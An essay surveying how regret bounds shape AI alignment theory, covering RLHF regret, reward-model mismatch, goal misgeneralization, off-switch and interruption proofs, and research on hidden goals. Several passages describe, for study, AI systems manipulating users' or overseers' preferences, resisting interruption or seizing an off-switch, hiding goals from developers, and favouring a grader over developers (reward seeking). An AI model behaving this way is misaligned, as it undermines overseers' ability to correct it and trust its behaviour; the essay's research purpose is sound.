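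Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the regret of greedy sampling grows only like ln T. They measured reward minus the penalty, and compared the learner with the best policy under the same penalty. Kang (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* that this measure makes the method look worse than it is. Kang counts only whether the response with the highest learned reward is really the best one, and proves that total regret then never exceeds a constant.

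Suppose there are two responses with true rewards 0.8 and 0.5, the original model gives each half the time, and η is 1. The learner estimates the rewards as 0.75 and 0.55. Its regret per round depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | With these estimates | With exact rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked response against the best response | 0 | 0 |
| Trained model against the best model under the same penalty | 0.001 | 0 |
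| Trained model against always giving the best response | 0.135 | 0.128 |

Kang uses the first comparison, and Wu and colleagues use the second. Under the third comparison, regret grows linearly even for a learner that knows the true rewards, because the penalty makes it give the worse response 43% of the time.

A later version of Kang's paper attributes the logarithmic regret to the second comparison requiring the right probability for every response, while the first requires only the right winner. Errors in the estimated rewards shrink roughly like 1/√t, and the loss under the second comparison is proportional to their square, so it adds up to about ln T. Under Kang's measure, the loss drops to zero as soon as the ranking is right. Kang at first attributed the logarithmic regret to the randomness of the trained model, which can't be the reason because a learner with exact rewards randomizes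 just as much and has no regret under the second comparison.

Kang's measure is close to simple regret, which ignores losses during the experiment. The measure suits developers who will eventually release a model that always gives its top-ranked response. It is less suitable for judging a model that serves users while it learns, because those users receive the sampled responses.

The proof also assumes that the best response leads by a minimum margin on every prompt. In Kang's simulation, with six possible responses, regret levelled off after about 100 rounds. The code generated random problems until it found one with a margin of at least 0.2 on all 20,000 simulated prompts, and the 47th was the first to qualify. The constant in the theorem can also be very large. For pairs of responses, rewards between −1 and 1, and η = 3, the bound on the number of rounds contains a factor of about 26 billion,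 which comes from the worst case for how rarely the trained model still gives the responses it needs to learn about.

### Accurate on average

Rarely sampled responses cause more trouble when developers fit a reward model once and then optimize against it. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved that a sufficiently low average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But they also proved that for any fixed level of error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. They call this an error-regret mismatch.

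Suppose a chatbot can answer a medical question in three ways:

| Response | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 60% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Vague advice | 39.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dangerous advice | 0.1% | 0 | 0.9 |

The reward model is exactly right on 99.9% of the data, and its average error is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. A chatbot that maximizes the learned reward always gives dangerous advice and has a regret of 0.8, while one that copied the data would have a regret of 0.12. Testing the reward model on 1,000 more examples from the same data could miss the problem, because there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the dangerous advice.

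For a single choice like this one, the guarantee takes a few lines to derive. Let D(a) be the share of the data with response a, and ε the average error. The chatbot prefers a worse response only if the reward model overrates that response, underrates the best one, or both. These two errors must add up to at least the regret. Each contributes to the average in proportion to its response's share, so

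Regret ≤ ε / (smallest D(a))

In the example, the bound on regret is 0.9. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, developers would need an average error of at most 0.0001. If they halve the smallest share, they also have to halve the error to keep the same guarantee.

Spreading the data more evenly helps when there are three responses, but a language model can give a vast number. If 1,000 of them are dangerous, at least one must make up 0.1% of the data or less, however the developers spread the data. The reward model can then overrate that response by 0.9 and still have an average error of at most 0.0009.

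A penalty for departing from the original model helps in some cases. If the original model gives the three responses as often as they appear in the data, the trained chatbot gives dangerous advice only 0.4% of the time with η = 10, but 97% of the time with η = 100. Fluri and colleagues show that mismatches can occur even with such penalties. For example, if the dangerous advice made up only one in a million examples, the same average error would allow it a learned reward of 900, which would overwhelm the penalty at η = 10. Capping learned rewards at 1 would prevent this failure.

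Collecting new comparisons during training, as in Kang's setting, also helps. The trained model gives an overrated response more often, so people have more chances to reject it. This works only if they recognise the problem and the response does no harm in the meantime.

### Searching for the worst case

A policy can also fail in rare situations even when the reward is correct. The CoinRun agent that kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with Savage's minimax regret rule.

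In one of their environments, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes and rewards lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may produce this behavior. If the cheese is always elsewhere after training, that mouse may get no reward.

Minimax training adds an adversary that chooses the mazes where the mouse's regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the mouse can see the whole maze and its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, it also comes within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of mazes the adversary could have chosen. Regret is a better target for the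 adversary than low reward, because an adversary looking for low reward could choose mazes that no mouse can solve.

The experiments used three simulated environments. In the first, cheese usually sat in a corner. In the second, it usually sat on a dish, and in the third, a mouse collected keys to open chests. Unusual levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of training, with 0% and 100% as baselines. Agents trained in the ordinary way on random levels pursued the wrong goal until unusual levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and chest environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. In the corner environment, every regret-based method already succeeded at 1%.

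The best method, called ACCEL, also edits levels to create similar ones. When the researchers gave it the exact highest score possible on each level, it was robust in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was unusual. That score is rarely known, so they also tried estimating it from the agent's best score so far. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely did well on unusual levels by chance, so the estimated regret for those levels was too low and the adversary didn't select them.

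Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable even in unusual levels, so their method addresses a different problem from the one Fluri and colleagues study. Using the method with a flawed reward model could make matters worse. In the medical example, a chatbot that gives sound advice has a measured regret of 0.1 because the reward model scores the dangerous advice higher. An adversary looking for high regret would select such questions and train the chatbot to answer them dangerously.

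### Open problems

Joar Skalse, who worked on both the Newcomb results and the paper with Fluri, sets out a research programme on these questions in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025). The goal is to find out which reward learning methods people can rely on, and to express the answers as regret bounds and similar guarantees.

One open problem is how to measure the distance between two reward functions. If the learned reward is off by at most δ for every state and action, and γ is the discount factor, the regret of the policy that maximizes it is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is 2 points out of a possible 100. But the largest difference between two reward functions can mislead. Doubling every reward can produce a large difference without changing any choice. Two functions that assign +0.001 and −0.001 to the same outcome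 differ very little but can lead to opposite choices. Skalse and colleagues have proposed STARC metrics, which compare how the two functions rank policies.

Skalse also asks whether performance declines gradually or suddenly as the learned reward moves away from the intended one, which methods converge to a good reward given enough data, and how to optimize safely when a reward is known to be slightly wrong.

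The hardest problem is probably misspecification, meaning that the learner has a wrong model of how people's choices relate to what they want. Much of Skalse's work concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour. If someone plans every evening to exercise the next day and never does, a method that assumes people carry out consistent plans may conclude that the person doesn't care about exercise. No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so Skalse asks whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. If they don't, Skalse thinks researchers should probably give up on inferring rewards this way.

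Skalse thinks a mathematical theory of outer alignment could be ready in one to three years, but says it wouldn't cover inner alignment, which may be the bigger problem. Even a complete theory would give only conditional guarantees. A bound that depends on the distance between the learned and the intended reward is useful only if that distance can be limited, and nobody observes the intended reward. The limit has to come from assumptions about people, and those assumptions need separate evidence.

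### When the AI changes what people want

All of this treats the intended reward as fixed, so critics can object that regret cannot represent an AI that changes what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a model for testing this objection, in which a person's preferences can change during a run, partly in response to the AI's actions.

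In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob originally values each exposure at −100, but after the first one he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each at +100. Suppose doing nothing is always worth 0 and the run lasts ten steps. The total value of each policy depends on which preferences count:

| Preferences that count | Always show them | Never show them |
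|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | 800 | 0 |
| Bob's original ones | −1,000 | 0 |

The AI that leaves Bob alone has a regret of 800 under his preferences at each step, but no regret under his original preferences. The AI that converts him has a regret of 1,000 under his original preferences. External regret, which keeps the recorded preferences fixed, is zero for both.

The objection is therefore wrong about the mathematics. A theorist can include Bob's preferences in the state, assign a value to each complete history and calculate regret as in any other MDP. But Carroll and colleagues point out that adding preferences to the state doesn't determine which of them should count, and neither does the regret bound. The same numbers could apply to an AI that persuades somebody to take up a sport they expected to hate.

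Always using the original preferences isn't a safe default. If Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the start, the AI would have to keep showing him the material, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count. Each either rewarded influence that people might object to or was so cautious that the AI could do nothing in many situations.

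## Did regret decide which alignment questions theorists took up?

Theorists have proved regret bounds for AI systems that explore within a safety limit, learn from comparisons or ask a mentor for help. They have proved far less about whether a model that behaves well in training is deceiving its developers. One possible explanation is that their tools favoured some questions over others:

1. Theorists prefer problems on which they can prove upper and lower bounds that match.
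2. Regret supplies such bounds when a problem has a numerical objective, a comparator and feedback.
3. Theorists therefore took up the alignment questions with these features and left the others.

The evidence suggests only that regret influenced which versions of a question theorists proved theorems about and what the solutions looked like. Theorists also worked on questions that don't suit regret.

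### A preference for provable problems

Learning theorists value matching upper and lower bounds. Audibert and Bubeck, for instance, closed a gap that amounted to a factor of about 1.5 with ten actions. Alignment theorists have accepted looser bounds because they wanted guarantees in settings where the standard theory offered none. Appel and Kosoy published upper and lower bounds for robust bandits that don't match, and Plaut and colleagues published a bound that can take 10⁴² rounds to become reassuring.

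Theorists' preference for problems where some kind of proof is possible is easier to document. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy says that deep learning is not the focus of the learning-theoretic agenda because nobody understands it mathematically. Kosoy also gives reasons unrelated to proofs, namely that future AI may use different algorithms and that the theory should cover people too, since an AI may have to learn their values.

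Christiano's training also fits the argument. Daniel Filan, introducing a podcast interview with Christiano, mentions a 2017 PhD in learning theory, and Christiano has said this background may be a source of bias. It probably helps explain why Christiano turned to online regret bounds in 2015. But Christiano also helped develop RLHF, which is mostly experimental, and debate, which draws on complexity theory. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, whose current programme isn't based on regret.

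### What a regret bound needs

A numerical objective, a comparator and feedback are not enough for a useful regret bound. The two-button problem has all three, but no learner can guarantee sublinear regret on it without outside help.

In that case, the question came first and regret influenced the answer. Kosoy wanted a guarantee against permanent mistakes and added a mentor to get one. A theorist who followed Taylor's advice and simply maximized expected utility could have left the mentor out. Regret is therefore a plausible reason so much of this theory involves asking for help.

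The assumption of a numerical objective extends well beyond regret. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) describe three dogmas of the field, one of which is the belief that every goal can be expressed as maximizing a reward. Another is the habit of modelling environments instead of agents, which may help explain why reinforcement learning theory offers little on deception, since deception depends on what happens inside the agent. Both dogmas would have had the same effect if theorists had measured success by PAC guarantees instead of regret.

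### Seven questions compared

| Question | Objective | Comparator | Feedback | Formal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | Reward and a safety cost | The best policy within the safety limit | Observed rewards and costs | Regret bounds, with violations counted separately |
| Asking for help | Reward or survival | The mentor or the best policy | The mentor's actions | Regret bounds |
| Reward learning | A reward the learner can't see | The best policy for that reward | People's choices | Regret bounds that assume a model of how people choose |
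| Accepting correction | A reward that may favour resisting | The best policy if nobody interrupts | Interruptions | Proofs about off-switches and interruptions |
| Influence on the overseer | Depends on which preferences count | Depends on the objective | Judgments the AI may have influenced | Models of changing preferences; causal diagrams |
| Deception in training | A reward that a deceptive model can also earn | An honest model | The same for both models | Equations for how traits spread; estimates from a model's weights |
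| Changing concepts | Stated in concepts the AI may abandon | No standard one | Labels in the old concepts | Methods for translating between concepts |

Safe exploration, asking for help and reward learning have the required features and also have regret bounds. This pattern doesn't show that regret decided which questions theorists took up. A question without a comparator can't have a regret bound, so the pattern would appear however theorists chose their problems. The argument also requires that theorists neglected the other four questions, but they have done formal work on all of them, some of it before Kosoy published the regret-centred agenda in 2018.

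In 2016, in work on getting agents to accept correction, Orseau and Armstrong asked whether interrupting an agent teaches it to avoid interruptions. They proved that under suitable conditions Q-learning, a standard algorithm, eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted. A theorist could measure regret against that policy, but the proof covers only what the agent learns in the end.

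The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, can be analyzed without a comparator. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person who knows the action's value decide. If the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person allows the action only when it is good. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 10q, so the robot should still wait when q is below 0.4. The result depends on the robot's uncertainty, because a robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting.

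Theorists have used causal diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what, to study how an AI might influence its overseer. An AI has a reason to change the overseer's opinions only if a path leads from its action through those opinions to its reward. Developers could cut the path by basing the reward on the opinions the overseer held before the AI acted. The diagram identifies the incentive but doesn't measure how much reward the AI loses. It also doesn't determine which opinions should count, which was the difficulty with Bob and the conspiracy theories too.

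An AI's concepts may change as it learns, and a goal stated in the old concepts may then lose its meaning. For example, an AI told to protect a species might learn that biologists no longer recognise that species as distinct. In 2011 Peter de Blanc proposed translating the goal by matching states that behave alike in the old and new models of the world. Regret could measure how well the AI pursues the goal, but only after the goal has been translated.

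Regret is also poorly suited to studying deception, because a deceptive model that gives the same answers as an honest one throughout training has the same regret over that period. A regret bound that also covers deployment would count the harm the deceptive model does later, but Christiano's version works only when the stakes are low.

### Where to start

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, contrasted two approaches to designing safe AI. Algorithms-first researchers start with a kind of algorithm that might lead to human-level AI and study how it could go wrong. Desiderata-first researchers start by stating what a safe AI should achieve, then look for an algorithm that provably achieves it. Byrnes placed Kosoy in the desiderata-first group, with regret bounds as the main kind of proof.

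One of Kosoy's criteria is the Hippocratic principle, which requires that the AI be no more likely to fail at a task than the person would be alone. Suppose the person has at most a 1% chance of falling into a trap in the next hour, and the AI draws five plans from its model of how the person acts. It picks the one it expects the person to judge best later. Each plan has at most a 1% chance of leading into a trap, so the AI's choice has at most a 5% chance. The AI takes over only if the expected benefit outweighs the extra risk.

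Safety arguments based on regret bounds address particular dangers indirectly. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that might seize control of its own off-switch. If doing so would lower its score, and a regret bound guarantees a high score, then the AI won't do it, and the proof doesn't need to mention off-switches. Byrnes found this suspiciously easy. If some kind of AI pursues the wrong goal unless developers add a specific safeguard, no good regret bound can hold for that kind of AI in general, so a valid proof would have to account for the safeguard.

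Kosoy claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including those that use deep learning, must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. On this view, regret applies to today's systems, but theorists haven't found the right prior for them. The claim may be true, but it gives developers no assurance about a particular model until someone identifies the prior and shows how fast regret falls.

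Byrnes doubted that the choice of starting point explained much of the disagreement and thought the kind of algorithm mattered more. A Bayesian learner adjusts the probabilities on a list of hypotheses without pursuing a goal. Brains pursue goals while they learn, and neural networks may too. Byrnes suspected that an AI must be able to pursue goals as it learns in order to invent new concepts, and that this ability makes it dangerous by default.

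Regret seems to affect which dangers a theorist discusses explicitly. But Kosoy left out off-switches in the belief that a sufficiently general bound would cover them, not for lack of a theorem about them.

### The UK institute's open problems

*Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment agenda, lists 59 numbered problems. Seven mention regret, seven mention deception, and only one mentions both. Most of the rest concern how training shapes a model, for example how quickly it forgets safety rules during further training, or whether the order of its training data changes its behaviour.

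AISI lists five of the seven regret problems among questions on which it knows of no earlier work. One is to prove a sublinear regret bound when the environment contains traps and may also lie outside the learner's hypotheses. The agenda calls such a bound "the first formal handle" on cases where one catastrophic action or a slightly wrong model undoes every safety guarantee. This overstates the gap, because Kosoy's 2019 theorem already covers traps when the hypotheses include the true environment, though a bound covering both difficulties together would be new.

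Another problem is whether an overseer can decline to judge unsafe questions and still keep regret bounded. Declining reduces the immediate risk but removes the difficult cases from the training data.

AISI's agenda poses some questions about reward learning without using regret. Suppose people care about something the agent can't observe directly, such as how much animals suffer, and the agent has its own observations and a few human judgments. AISI asks when these data determine the true reward, and how many judgments the agent needs to learn it to a given accuracy. If the data don't determine the reward, the agent might still be able to find upper and lower limits on it. For example, if the agent knows that an action's value is between −3 and 5, and that only values below −100 are catastrophic, it can rule out a catastrophe.

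The agenda's questions about deception include what statistic would reveal when a model is hiding a goal that differs from its training objective, and whether developers could forecast how large a model has to be before that statistic rises sharply. Answering these questions requires a reliable measurement but no comparator.

The list is evidence that people who set research priorities in learning theory consider much more than regret, but it doesn't show what theorists have chosen to work on in the past. A citation study could test more directly whether regret influenced those choices, for example by comparing how much work was published on each question before and after someone stated it as a regret problem.

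### Theory that doesn't rest on regret

Debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE by watching two ideal debaters. A judge who can only check a single written argument can settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class.

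For example, in a game where each side makes ten moves and always has ten options, a written winning strategy for the first player has to cover up to 10¹⁰ sequences of replies. In a debate about whether the first player can force a win, one AI plays the supposed winning strategy and the other tries to beat it, so the judge follows only 20 moves. The theorem assumes that both play perfectly. As AISI points out, a guarantee about an equilibrium holds only if training gets close enough to it, and regret bounds can help with that step.

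Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to statements that are already true or false but that nobody has had time to check, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even. It treats these probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept pricing "even" at 0.9 for one digit after another, a trader could sell shares that pay a dollar if the digit is even and make an average of about 40 cents on each.

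The traders resemble the tests in calibration theory, but the market doesn't have to match anyone's total payoff. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the prices converge but did not give a useful rate. Theorists took up the problem anyway, which suggests that they did not work only on problems with matching bounds.

ARC wants to analyse a model's weights to estimate how often the model would behave catastrophically. Ordinary testing is little help when failures are very rare. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. ARC's methods do not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

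One of its examples is estimating how many numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. A number scores 1 if it has an even number of them and −1 otherwise. If 1,000 randomly chosen numbers have a total score of 60, someone relying on the sample would estimate an average of 0.06 for all the numbers. ARC's estimator starts at zero, since even and odd seem equally likely, and adjusts only for the numbers already checked. It gives 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. The true average is very close to zero, so ARC's estimate is better.

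The central conjecture is that, for any type of network, such a method can do at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks. Sampling is the benchmark, much as a comparator is in regret theory, but the researchers compare the accuracy of estimates, not payoffs. If the method worked on trained models, developers could train a model to reduce its estimated chance of catastrophe.

ARC's researchers do take tractability into account. ARC's overview lists as an advantage that they can hand parts of this work to academics, each studying a type of network or program they know well. It describes the question of what an AI should be aligned to as the most neglected part of the agenda, but attributes this to how few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider field, not to any difficulty in stating the question as a theorem.

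Other researchers use equations from evolutionary biology to study how traits spread in training. Suppose a trait appears in a share p of a model's answers, and those answers earn Δ more reward on average than the others. In a simple version of the theory, each training step changes p by about

κ p(1 − p)Δ

where κ depends on the learning rate. With κ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, the trait spreads from 1% of answers to 99% in about 460 steps. If no answer shows the trait to begin with, it can't spread at all.

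A trait can spread even if the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded only the quality of answers. A trait that tended to accompany high quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany low quality became rarer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests a similar equation on a language model. Its developers estimated the learning constant from one run and compared the predicted reward gains with the results of 318 runs. They could predict behaviour after reinforcement learning more accurately by considering both how common it was beforehand and how much reward it earned.

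In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. They want to test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about misaligned traits. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If training includes 100 kinds of task in equal proportion, it can reinforce a general strategy on every task but a skill specific to one kind on only 1% of them.

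This theory addresses deception more directly than regret does because it describes which traits training favours, whereas regret measures how far the model falls short of a comparator. But a hidden goal that makes no difference to the reward has Δ = 0, so the simple equation predicts that training will neither spread nor remove it. Researchers would need another way to find out how common the goal was at the start.

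### Funding and experiments

Funding doesn't seem to explain why Kosoy chose regret. Kosoy told Petillo that the work began in spare time, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offered to pay for it after seeing the results. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund later made full-time work possible. MIRI researchers also developed logical induction, so the institute supported more than one kind of theory. It has since turned to public outreach and policy because its leaders believe there is too little time to develop the theory. Funding may therefore have affected how much alignment theory people produced more than it affected whether they used regret.

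The success of experiments is a stronger rival explanation, because researchers who can test a trained model have less need for a theorem about it. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that training on realistic situations that call for beneficial traits improved results on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted when people tried to undermine them.

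Experiments have also tested models' motives. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 but did not find the effect.

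A theory of how traits spread might explain why the two models differ. Apollo Research worked on both the o3 experiment and the new framework, so in this case theorists chose a question because they had measurements they wanted to explain.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now prove new theorems in learning theory, so difficult proofs may become less of a reason to avoid a question. One example, close to reward learning, is *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026). In each round, a learner watches someone choose from a new set of options and tries to make equally good choices. The person's objective is an unknown linear function of d features. The learner's total regret is of order √d however many rounds there are, which is the best possible rate. An earlier method that runs faster has regret of order d. With 100 features, the two rates are 10 and 100, ignoring other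 factors.

Colosseum, an automated system built on Google's Gemini 4, found the entire original proof. The authors checked and edited it, and verified the results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The guarantee extends to people who sometimes choose badly, even if the learner doesn't know beforehand how large their mistakes will be. But it assumes that their choices reflect one fixed objective.

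AI has also contributed to Kosoy's programme. Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with using their accumulated notes to improve their regret bound to order √T.

Some of this work has been very fast. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) concerns inputs that an opponent can influence but not choose exactly, a condition similar to the one Plaut and colleagues use. In July and August 2026, its authors worked with GPT-5.6 Sol to prove a bound that grows like T^(3/4). On September 6, GPT-6 Astra suggested a change to the algorithm, which became the basis of the final paper. The next day, another researcher asked Astra about a related problem and got a four-page note containing the key idea for *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (2026), although the final proof is substantially different.

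AI also helps with impossibility results. ChatGPT helped construct the example that forces linear regret in *Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence* (2026). AI can also reduce the work of checking proofs. GPT-6 Astra produced the Lean version of the proof for *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (2026).

How people state a problem still matters. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026) describes how researchers reduced a question about stochastic gradient descent to an elementary inequality with an exponent α. Proving the inequality for α = 1 would have answered the question. AI proved a version close to the best possible, but the inequality fails for any α above 0.753, so the obstacle was the human reduction. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to 0.001 takes about 10,000 steps with an exponent of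 0.75, and 1,000 with an exponent of 1. When the researchers asked AI models to solve the original problem alone, one replied that it could not honestly provide a complete solution. Colosseum's proof came only a few months later, so this may be weak evidence about current systems.

AI may therefore increase regret's advantage for a while. A regret problem has a precise quantity to bound and often a known lower bound to aim for, so researchers can give it to an AI and check the answer. Many questions about deception aren't yet precise enough for this. For example, ARC hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, which could help against both deception and reward hacking. But nobody has yet stated this goal as a well-defined conjecture, so researchers would first need AI to help them work out what to prove.
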